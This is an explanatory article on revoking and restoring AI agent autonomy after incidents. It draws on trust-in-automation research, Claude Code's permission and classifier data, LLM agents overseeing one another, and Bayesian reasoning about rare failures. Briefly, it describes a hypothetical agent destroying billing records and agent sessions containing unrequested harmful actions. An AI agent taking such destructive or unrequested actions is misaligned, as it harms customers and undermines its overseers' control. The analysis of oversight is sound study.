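# Withdrawing and restoring AI autonomy after an incident

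## What does it mean to grant an AI system autonomy and take it back?

An AI agent is software that uses one or more AI models to act as well as write, for example by editing files, sending messages, running code or changing database entries. Its autonomy is the range of actions it may take without a person or another system approving each one first. People who deploy agents often grant them very little autonomy at first and add more as the agents build up a record of successes and failures. Some agents with good records then fail badly. An incident is a failure or unauthorised action serious enough to raise the question of withdrawing autonomy. Revocation is the withdrawal of some or all of that autonomy, and restoration is its later return, all at once or in steps. AI developers and regulators faced such decisions several times in 2026.

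Graded autonomy is much older than today's AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry's standard, SAE J3016, sorts driving automation into levels. For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) proposed five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, each named after the user's remaining role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent takes the lead, an approver steps in only to approve risky actions, and an observer monitors the agent.

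Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the agent is capable of. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak one can have a lot of autonomy on a simple, well-bounded task. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) makes a similar point with its "Allowed Autonomy Level", which concerns how much accountability an organisation is willing to take on for an agent. The separation matters after an incident because the agent's owner can change what it is allowed to do the same day, while making it more reliable may take months.

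### How autonomy grows

Review means checking a proposed action before the system carries it out. In the simplest scheme, a person reviews every action at first, then a sample of them, then none.

Utah has approved a similar arrangement in medicine, a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients who already have one from a licensed provider. According to a contract summary by the pharmacy benefit manager Healthesystems, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians check every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the first two phases the same way, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program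 in Utah* describes the second as a review of a 10% sample. Under the terms in the contract summary, the main increase in autonomy comes at patient 251, when the AI's decisions can take effect before a physician has reviewed them. The later move to sampling affects how many errors physicians find but doesn't change the AI's autonomy.

The pilot has progressed slowly and was still in phase one after seven months. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents, but the office wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions. By seven months, physicians had agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare, and considered 31% of its decisions not to renew overly cautious.

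In other cases, autonomy grows through habit, without a schedule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching for trouble.

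Several 2026 proposals would turn the habit into a rule. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, describes autonomy as something an agent "earns and can lose". Its five levels range from only suggesting code to merging and deploying it unattended. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) assigns autonomy separately for each skill. An agent first observes, then drafts work that a supervisor reviews in full, then produces outputs that a person must approve before they have any outside effect, and finally works alone while a person handles exceptions. To advance, the agent needs evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation. The main evidence is the correction rate, the share of a batch of outputs that a human had to correct.

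Weber and Taneja point out that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is good or that the reviewer has stopped looking. They recommend seeded checks at intervals to test whether the reviewer is still paying attention.

An AI system's long clean record may partly reflect careless review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers caught it. The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer guarding a live system. However, the 97% figure comes from real use and is also consistent with careless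 review.

In August 2026 Anthropic responded by making an automated check the default for many users. A classifier, a model trained to sort actions into safe and risky, now checks each action and blocks those it judges risky. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Each action still needs approval before it runs, so the change mainly replaced the reviewer.

### The billing database

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent proposes and carries out changes to a company's billing database. It completes 1,000 changes without failure, then makes one that destroys customer records.

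The company does not know whether its agent is sound, and would fail once in 10,000 changes, or unsound, and would fail once in 100. Before the agent has any record, the two are equally likely. Reviewing a change costs $5, and a failure costs $40,000.

Real agents do not fall into two distinct kinds, and companies rarely know their agents' failure rates this well. The numbers make it possible to state precisely how people disagree about what to do next.

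### Trust, reliance and reliability

The manager who has to explain the lost records to customers will probably trust the agent less. Trust here means an overseer's willingness to depend on a system, which researchers measure with ratings or by how much the overseer checks. Reliance is what the overseer actually does with the system's output. Lee and See, in their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, call trust an attitude and reliance a behaviour. Either can occur without the other. An operator may trust an automated system but have no time to engage it. A manager who no longer trusts the billing agent may keep approving its changes because invoices are due on Friday.

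Trustworthiness is how reliable a system is at the task in question, whatever anyone thinks of it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust.

A failure can change the manager's trust in the agent by more or less than the evidence justifies. The destroyed records are evidence about the agent's failure rate to the extent that an unsound agent was more likely than a sound one to destroy them. The manager's trust also depends on how bad the damage was, how surprising it was and who got the blame. In experiments, people's trust typically falls further after a failure than it rises after a success, a pattern known as trust asymmetry. This does not by itself show that people are overreacting, since a failure can be much more informative than a success.

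Two more ideas in Lee and See help explain why the gap opens. One is functional specificity, the degree to which a person trusts each part of a system separately. A manager whose trust has low specificity may stop trusting the agent with address corrections because it failed at deletions. The other is that trust can be fragile when it has only one basis, but quite stable when it has several, such as past performance and an understanding of how the system works. A company that knows its agent only through 1,000 successes has little other reason to trust it after a failure.

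People can also keep relying on an automated system after it stops being reliable. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Even with perfectly calibrated trust in the billing agent, the company would still have to decide how much risk to accept. It might conclude that the agent is probably sound and still bring review back, because a failure costs so much more than a check. To decide, the company needs to know both costs as well as the agent's record.

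### What a revocation rule has to settle

Anyone who writes a rule for revoking an AI system's autonomy must decide what triggers the revocation, how much autonomy to remove, and what to do with the system's earlier record.

The trigger is the event or measured threshold that starts revocation. For the billing agent, one destroyed set of records could be enough, or the company could wait until failures pass a certain rate. Weber and Taneja chose a rate, so that ordinary noise would not keep moving a skill between tiers. When the correction rate exceeds the limit, the system automatically demotes the skill. It does the same when the agent's inputs differ too much from those it was built for. Claude Code uses a count instead, and returns the agent to manual approval if the classifier blocks it three times in a row or twenty times in a session.

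A trigger need not involve a failure in live use. Under *Soei*, an agent can lose a level because a model upgrade makes it do worse when the developer replays old tests. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) goes further and would tie authority to the conditions under which the supporting evidence was gathered. If someone evaluated a trading agent in calm markets, a severe market disruption would be a reason to cut its authority even though the agent has not changed. By contrast, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets either side terminate at any time and for any reason.

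The second choice is how much autonomy to remove. Shajari lists options short of a full stop for the trading agent: smaller position limits, human approval of each trade, or recommendations only. The billing company could require review of deletions or of every change, or remove the agent's access to the database. Termination in Utah is less gradual because it ends all of Doctronic's protection under the agreement. If obligations are unmet, though, the draft lets the office ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem before nullification.

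A cut in autonomy also has to apply to work already under way. Shajari describes a trade that is approved and then waits in a queue while new evidence leads to a lower trading limit. A program that treats the queued trade as approved will still execute it, under authority that no longer exists. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the agent's authority and stamping every approval with the current number. A checkpoint just before execution then rejects any action whose number is out of date.

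The third choice is how to treat the 1,000 good changes. The company could keep them on the record and add one failure, or it could reset the record so that the agent must earn its autonomy again from the start. Many rules fall between these two, sometimes implicitly. To regain a tier under Weber and Taneja, a skill must pass the ordinary promotion test again and get a new human authorisation. The test compares the latest batch of outputs with one from three batches earlier, so anything older doesn't count. Read literally, it also requires the correction rate to have fallen, so a skill with no corrections in either batch could never pass. Under Claude Code's rule, discarding the record helps the agent, because the limit of twenty blocks applies within a session and new sessions start in auto mode by default.

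### Two ways to be wrong

After the incident, the billing company can err by letting the AI system keep autonomy that is no longer justified or by withdrawing autonomy that still is. Lee and See discuss similar mistakes, which they call misuse (relying on automation inappropriately) and disuse (rejecting what it can do).

If the agent is unsound and keeps its autonomy, the company risks another $40,000 failure, and its customers risk losing their records again. Lee and See cite a worse case from aviation, the crash of an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control in time.

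If the agent is sound and loses its autonomy, the company pays $5 for every change it reviews and waits longer for each one. Lee and See describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging), though some of that difference may reflect who adopts auto mode. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report when a correct change goes through late.

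Withdrawing autonomy may not improve safety much if the review that replaces it is poor. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This was not a controlled experiment, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include most companies' billing databases.

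## How far does trust fall after a failure, and how fast does it return?

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how far people's trust in an automated system falls after a failure and how long it stays low. Most of the systems they used were far simpler than the billing agent.

John Lee and Neville Moray published the founding experiment in 1992. Their participants operated a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could run automatically or by hand. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked properly and dropped steeply after each fault.

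Lee and Moray then wrote an equation in which trust after each trial depends on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault occurred. Because trust carries over from one trial to the next, a single fault keeps it down for a while even if the pump works perfectly afterward.

### Failures move trust more than successes do

Lee and Moray's participants saw only two faults. To find out whether the pattern holds when failures are common, Yang and colleagues tested 75 people on a memory task. Participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. Then, in 40 trials, they picked the picture they had seen from a pair. In each trial they made a first choice, saw an automated aid's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid on a sliding scale, scored from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the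 time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not how often it erred.

On average, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. To isolate the aid's effect, Yang and colleagues compared trials in which the participant's answers were the same and only the recommendation differed. When both of the participant's answers were wrong, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by 4.2 points and a correct one raised it by 1.6. When both answers were right, the figures were 3.7 and 1.2. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, a difference expressed in standard deviations) were 0.66 and 0.62, usually considered medium.

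A failure therefore cancelled the effect of about three successes. At that rate, trust should fall over time if an aid is right less than about 75% of the time, and rise if it is right more often. Trust ratings after the last trial roughly fit this, averaging 56.6 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 73.8 for the 80% aid and 81.6 for the 90% aid.

This asymmetry is quite mild. At the same ratio, three or four good changes would restore the billing manager's trust after the destroyed records. Hardly anyone would expect that, so the average drop in trust after a wrong hint in a memory game is a poor guide to what happens after a serious incident.

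Trust in the experiment depended partly on factors that had little to do with the aid's quality. When a participant's first answer was right and the aid then recommended the wrong picture, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant ended up with the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one (d = 0.36). The aid had made the same mistake in both cases. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant's first answer was wrong and by 1.2 when it was right. By analogy, the billing manager might lose less trust in the agent if a reviewer caught a destructive change in time, although the mistake would be just as informative about the agent.

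### Severity and timing

In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied how bad an error was and when it came. Their 364 participants worked with an image classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as social media moderators looking for content harmful to children. Each participant saw 14 images. In most conditions the classifier raised one false alarm, at the start, at the end or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had already judged which false alarms were severe and which were minor. Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a scale from 1 to 5.

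Trust averaged 3.03 in the severe conditions and 3.27 in the minor ones. It was lowest when a severe error came last, at 2.72, compared with 3.35 when a minor error came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The effect of a late severe error was statistically significant only in the military setting, where people who saw one rated their trust 0.85 points lower than people who saw no error. In the social media setting, the difference was 0.55 points and could easily have been chance. Early errors and minor errors had little effect.

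The experiment had 16 conditions with about 23 people in each, so it could have missed smaller effects. The timing result is also hard to interpret. Participants who saw an error on the last image may have trusted the classifier less because the error was recent or because they saw no correct classifications after it.

Other evidence on the timing of errors is mixed. Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* summarises a project in which early errors did more damage than later ones. In a student study on the website of the Berlin University Alliance, people rated an AI adviser as less trustworthy after a late error than after an early one, but followed its advice just as much. The evidence on severity is easier to apply to the billing agent, whose failure was severe and recent.

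### How trust comes back

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) followed trust over a longer stretch of work. They trained 88 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check the diagnosis against the raw readings before accepting it. The researchers warned the students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students, and its last was wrong for all of them.

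The trust results come from the students who worked with the aid for four half-hour blocks. Among those who had not seen an early failure, trust ratings rose over the first three blocks. Then, after 20 correct diagnoses, the aid failed and their ratings dropped to slightly below the starting level. This fall was far steeper than the one in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why, but one difference is that these students had come to expect correct diagnoses, while the people in the memory task saw the aid fail every few trials.

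Trust dropped sharply among the students who saw an early failure and was still down after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, though by less than the first.

Students who experienced an early failure also looked at more of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis (97.4%, compared with 92.0% among the others), and the gap did not close during the session. When the aid failed at the end, 4.5% of them accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand made no significant difference. An early failure therefore made the students better overseers, with only a little extra checking. Even so, of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had looked at every reading that could have shown them it was wrong.

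Trust in language models can recover slowly too. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States (PNNL, 2025) describes an experiment in which people rated a model's trivia answers. Their trust dropped immediately after an error and recovered far more slowly than their ratings of the answers' reliability. Participants could apparently see that the answers were good again before they were willing to trust the model. Three strategies for softening the effect of the error did not change the speed of recovery.

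In an experiment, U.S. Army researchers found that people's confidence in a robot fell after it made a mistake, even when the robot showed them its reasoning. The Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports on their paper, *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human–Robot Interaction*.

A system can also start badly and improve gradually, for example as its developer fixes it. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) gave people an aid for deciding which colour was dominant in an image, and changed its reliability over 300 trials. Trust fell when the aid's reliability dropped from 100% to 50%, but also when it rose from 50% to 100%. Trust rose only in a group whose aid improved from 70% to 100%.

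When choosing between two colours, an aid that is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, so it makes sense that people lost trust in it early. Its later improvement should have restored that trust, even if each failure counts for three successes. Trust may not have returned because participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could notice the aid improving only by comparing it with their own uncertain judgements. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using an automated system only once it is reliable enough. The same reasoning would count against putting the billing agent back to work when it is only partly repaired.

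Later experiments from the same laboratory did not reproduce the decline. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, analysed 80 people whose aid either improved from 50% to 100% reliability or deteriorated from 100% to 50%. Trust stayed flat in both groups. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told another 80 people the correct answer after every trial, and trust still did not follow the aid's reliability. People who had started with a perfect aid trusted it more throughout, even after its reliability had fallen to 50%. People therefore do not always lose trust in a system that starts badly and improves. The more consistent finding is that trust ratings respond weakly to gradual change in either direction, and that first impressions can last.

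### When trust does not collapse

Individuals varied widely around the averages in these studies. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the average loss of trust after a failure was about as large as its standard deviation across participants, so some people must have lost almost no trust and others at least twice the average.

One study sorted people using an automated threat detector into three groups by how their trust changed during the task. One group, the "disbelievers", were the least likely to follow the detector's recommendations blindly. A model based on personal characteristics predicted which group someone belonged to with 70% accuracy. If a company leaves revocation to whoever is supervising at the time, these differences could lead one manager to revoke an agent's autonomy after an incident and another to leave it unchanged after the same incident.

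Average trust does not always fall after a failure. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), people working with a robot trusted it less after a block without errors and more after a later phase in which it failed. The researchers had expected neither result. In the pilot study reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), an AI system gave participants, mostly nurses, correct and incorrect recommendations on 21 cases. Trust declined over one series of cases but stayed fairly stable over another, and the researchers warn against concluding that AI errors always erode trust.

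Reliance can also change independently of reported trust. Holland and colleagues measured how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their own. People switched more as the aid improved and less as it deteriorated, although their trust ratings stayed flat. The changes were small, and only the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Rittenberg and colleagues did not measure reliance directly, but their participants with an improving aid got better at the task while reporting less trust, which suggests they were still using the aid.

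*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports a similar split among 131 people who classified images with advice presented as coming from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Participants' scores on a standard measure of how well they told the categories apart fell from 2.0 to about 1.3 while the advice was poor and returned to 2.0 afterwards. Their trust ratings changed during the bad phase and did not return to the earlier level. It is unclear whether the ratings rose or fell, because the article's abstract describes a rise and its results section a fall.

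Surveys are therefore a weak test of whether an organisation oversees its AI differently after an incident. Counting how often reviewers open and inspect changes would be more informative.

### When the overseer is an AI system

AI systems now review one another's work, as Claude Code's classifier does. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) tested how language models respond to a partner's failures, measuring trust by how often the models paid to check the partner's work.

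In Chen's experiment, four agents play a series of escape games. Each agent knows only its own arithmetic puzzle, and the team needs all four answers to form the escape password. The agents cannot see one another's answers, only who has endorsed them. Each agent starts with four coins, and in each round it can pass, spend one coin to solve another agent's puzzle itself, or submit a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the agent that submitted it. If no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random, so endless checking is dangerous too. An agent that escapes scores its remaining coins.

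Three of the agents run on the model under test. The fourth follows a script that determines whether its answer is right in each game. The others can only infer that its answer was wrong from a check that produces a different answer or a password that fails.

Some models check more than others, whoever their partners are. Chen therefore compared each model with a version of itself that kept no memory between games. This version reasoned normally within a game but could not know whether a partner had been reliable in earlier ones. If the version with memory checked less, Chen counted the difference as trust.

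When their partner was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60% to 85% less than their no-memory versions. GPT-5.4 mini's checking fell by less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's barely fell. The table shows the average number of checks per game, and its last column covers the games after a single failure in the first game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | After one failure in the first game |
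|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Chen concludes that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. Models began checking a partner with a clean record less within a few games. When the partner began with a failure, they reduced their checking only gradually, and most did not return to their lowest level within the 11 games. Individual models varied a lot, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as its no-memory version, despite ten correct games after the failure, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more on average than it did with a partner that had never failed.

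Chen also tested a partner that failed after building up a record. It was right for three games, wrong for two and then right again. In the games where the partner was right, Opus averaged 2.5 checks per game and Sonnet 2.9. Both figures are higher than with a partner that was always right but well below the no-memory level. Although the averages include the three games before the failures, they suggest that neither model completely discarded the partner's earlier record.

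The models also differed in which agents they checked. After the single early failure, 48% of GPT-5.1's checks went to the partner that had failed, compared with 7% in its no-memory version. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was 28%, compared with 3%. Opus and Sonnet kept checking the whole team, including agents that had never been wrong. This resembles what Lee and See call low functional specificity in people, where trust attaches to a whole system rather than to its parts.

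Two failures close together had a longer effect than two spread apart, at least at the start of a run. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at a partner that failed in games 1 and 2, and 24% at one that failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen's explanation is that a model carries its history forward as a short summary, which is more likely to describe the partner as unreliable after two failures in a row.

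Two details in Chen's results weaken this finding. The models made almost the same total number of checks in both cases, so spacing affected where they checked more than how much. And when the adjacent failures came in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed only 27% of its checks at the partner, a smaller share than after the spaced failures. How early the failures come may therefore matter as much as whether they are clustered.

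Heavy checking did not protect Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that did most of it. Across the runs with failures, its agents survived about 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1, and 99% of the Gemini agents' deaths came from rounds in which no agent submitted a password. This result depends heavily on the game's penalty for delay, and a billing company that holds back a change for a day is unlikely to suffer anything comparable.

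The samples are small, with five runs per model for the reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures, and Chen treats the differences between models as descriptive. The puzzles involve only one- and two-digit arithmetic. The agents are teammates, so none of them can take away another's permissions. Still, the no-memory version suggests that companies can build an automated reviewer either to remember an agent's past failures or to judge each action without knowing the agent's record, a choice they do not have with human reviewers.

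### From the laboratory to months of oversight

Most of the experiments with people were short. Laboratory participants in Yang and colleagues' study took about nine minutes to complete the 40 trials, and Freel and colleagues' whole study took about 14 minutes. The students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study spent up to two hours with their aid. The billing agent's manager, by contrast, might watch it for months before it fails.

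Long experience could make the fall in trust smaller or larger. According to *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (2026), trust typically stabilises as people become familiar with a system. A manager with a settled opinion of the agent might therefore react less to one failure. But a failure after 1,000 good changes may be more of a shock than one after 20. None of these experiments tested a system that fails so rarely.

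Studies with repeated sessions are a little closer to working life. In one experiment from *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), 23 people used a partially automated car in five sessions. Their trust rose slightly during the early drives, slipped a little between them, and fell during the fifth, when the system failed. That was the last session, so the experiment could not measure how trust recovers. The dips between drives suggest that trust can change while a system is out of use, which matters if a company suspends an agent for several weeks.

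Successes are also easier to see in a laboratory. In the memory task, participants learned within moments whether their answer was right. Correct changes to a billing database usually attract no attention, so a manager might see little evidence to offset the memory of the failure. Or the manager might soon get busy with something else and go back to approving changes without much thought.

The participants had little to lose. Yang and colleagues paid a performance bonus of $1 to $5, and most of the studies used students or people recruited online. A professional overseer may have to explain a second failure to customers or a regulator, so they might keep review in place even after their own trust has returned.

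Participants in most of the studies could ignore or check a system's advice but could not change what it was allowed to do. Lee and Moray's operators came closest to doing so, because they could switch a pump to manual control. A company that takes away an agent's database access has to find people to do or review the work, and someone later has to take responsibility for restoring access.

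## Is the steep fall a bias or sound reasoning about rare failures?

The trust asymmetry in these experiments would be a bias if successes and failures were equally informative. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, lets us calculate how much more informative a failure is than a success when a system rarely fails.

### What one failure is worth

The billing company starts with odds of 1 to 1 that its agent is sound (one failure in 10,000 changes) rather than unsound (one in 100). After each change, the company multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the agent is sound divided by its probability if the agent is unsound.

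A sound agent gets a change right with probability 0.9999 and an unsound one with probability 0.99, so each success multiplies the odds that the agent is sound by 0.9999/0.99, or 1.01. A sound agent fails with probability 0.0001 and an unsound one with probability 0.01, so each failure divides the odds by 100. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the odds have been multiplied by 1.01^*s* / 100^*f*. It takes about 463 successes to make up for one failure, because 1.01^463 is about 100.

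After 1,000 successes, the odds that the agent is sound are about 21,000 to 1. When the agent then destroys the customer records, the odds fall to about 210 to 1. That is a steep fall, but the company should still be more than 99% confident that its agent is sound, because an unsound agent would typically have failed about ten times by then.

The same failure after only 200 successes would cut the odds that the agent is sound from about 7.3 to 1 to about 0.07 to 1, so the agent would probably be unsound.

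| Successes before the failure | Odds of a sound agent before the failure | Odds after it | Probability of a sound agent after it | Chance that the next change fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.01 to 1 | 1% | 1 in 101 |
| 200 | 7.3 to 1 | 0.07 to 1 | 7% | 1 in 107 |
| 463 | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 1 in 198 |
| 1,000 | 21,000 to 1 | 210 to 1 | 99.5% | 1 in 6,800 |

Some asymmetry is correct whenever the overseer expects more successes than failures. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, uses a general property of Bayesian beliefs: if people expected the next piece of evidence to raise or lower their belief on average, they would already have changed it. If successes are common and each one raises confidence slightly, a rare failure has to lower it a lot. For a billing agent with no record, one success raises the probability that the agent is sound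 from 50% to 50.25%, and one failure lowers it to 1%. The fall is about 197 times as large as the rise because a success is about 197 times as likely as a failure.

By the same reasoning, a Bayesian who expected an aid to be right three times in four would lose three times as much confidence after a failure as they gained after a success. Yang and colleagues found roughly this ratio with aids that were right 70% to 90% of the time. The comparison is loose because trust ratings are not probabilities, but the ratio alone is not evidence of bias.

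A failure is not informative just because it is rare. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, point out that a Bayesian draws the same conclusion from a signal if it becomes rarer by the same factor under every hypothesis. If sound agents failed once in a million changes and unsound ones once in 10,000, a failure would still divide the odds that an agent is sound by 100. But each success would be much weaker evidence, so the agent would need about 46,500 of them to make up for one failure.

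Heavy damage does not make a failure informative either. If a power cut corrupts the database during a change, the company may lose every customer record and learn nothing about its agent, because the power cut was equally likely with both types of agent.

### What the calculation assumes

The company could not be sure of any of the assumptions behind these numbers. The calculation allows for only two types of agent, but an agent that fails once in 1,000 changes would fit the record better than either. Models that treat the failure rate as unknown avoid this problem.

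The calculation also assumes the changes are independent. If 900 of the 1,000 were nearly identical address corrections, they would be little evidence of how the agent handles deletions, and the company should count them as far fewer than 900 successes.

The agent must also have stayed the same. If its developer replaced the underlying model after the 800th change, the current agent has only 200 successes, and the table's row for 200 may be a better guide than the row for 1,000.

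Finally, the calculation assumes that someone notices every failure. If the company notices only half of them, an unsound agent can go much longer without a known failure, so 1,000 apparently good changes raise the odds that the agent is sound to only about 143 to 1. One noticed failure then cuts those odds to 1.4 to 1. This worry is realistic, since most of the paid testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts missed a clearly dangerous command.

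Repetitive tasks, a changed agent and unnoticed failures all weaken the evidence from the successes more than that from the failure. The company should therefore treat 210 to 1 as optimistic.

### Slovic's asymmetry principle

Psychologists explain the asymmetry differently. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is "typically created rather slowly, but it can be destroyed in an instant". This idea, the asymmetry principle, draws on negativity bias, the tendency to notice bad information more than good and give it more weight.

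Slovic and colleagues asked people how much each of 45 statements about the management of a nuclear power plant would change their trust, for example that it kept good records or poor ones. Eiser and White (2006) report a new analysis of the data in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. Negative statements lowered trust by an average of 4.73 on a scale that ran to 7 in each direction, and positive ones raised it by 3.07.

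Slovic also offered a reason that involves no bias. Bad events tend to be specific and easy to see, while good ones are often indistinct. He asked how many positive events one day of safe operation at a nuclear plant represents. A correct change to a billing database is just as easy to overlook, and it raises the odds by only 1%.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, later tested whether bad news affects everyone's trust more than good news does. They surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food, which most of the public viewed unfavourably. Negative events had more effect on trust overall and among people with intermediate views, but people who were clearly for or against the technology interpreted events to fit their existing views. Some of the asymmetry in Slovic's data may therefore come from asking about nuclear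 power, which many participants probably disliked already.

Prior trust also tends to persist after new information. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) found in two surveys that people who already distrusted the nuclear or food industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. Bayes' rule predicts this, because two people who start with different odds and learn the same thing end up with different odds.

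The people who distrusted the nuclear industry also judged bad news to be more informative than good news. This is harder to justify, since the likelihood ratio of an event does not depend on the prior odds. It could be reasonable if they doubted the good news. Noor and Yang show that a Bayesian who is unsure how a signal was produced can behave in ways that look non-Bayesian.

Eiser and White describe a study in which Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people's attitudes to nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident and contacted the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still strongly predicted their later ones.

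The gap between the effects of bad and good news on trust also depends on whether the news concerns a single event or a general policy. White and Eiser (2005), in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, separated Slovic's statements into these two kinds. Bad events changed trust by 5.10 points and good events by 2.50, while bad policies changed it by 4.35 and good policies by 3.64. In a second study with new statements and a shorter scale, good and bad policies at nuclear plants had almost the same effect, and good policies in the pharmaceutical industry changed trust more than bad ones did.

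White and Eiser conclude that people respond to how diagnostic information is, meaning how well it separates trustworthy managers from untrustworthy ones, which is also what the likelihood ratio measures. Even a badly run plant has many uneventful days, so one more is weak evidence of good management. A good training policy is stronger evidence because it affects many days at once.

These studies have limits as evidence about overseers. Siegrist (2021) points out in *Trust and Risk Perception* that most research on trust in this field relies on surveys, which can show little about cause and effect. The participants in Slovic's study were also reacting to hypothetical news about a plant they did not run. Still, the results suggest that the asymmetry principle is too simple and that people's reactions depend partly on the strength of the evidence.

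### Do people react too strongly?

To show that people overreact to failures, researchers need to know the right reaction. Probability judgements have an agreed right answer, unlike trust ratings.

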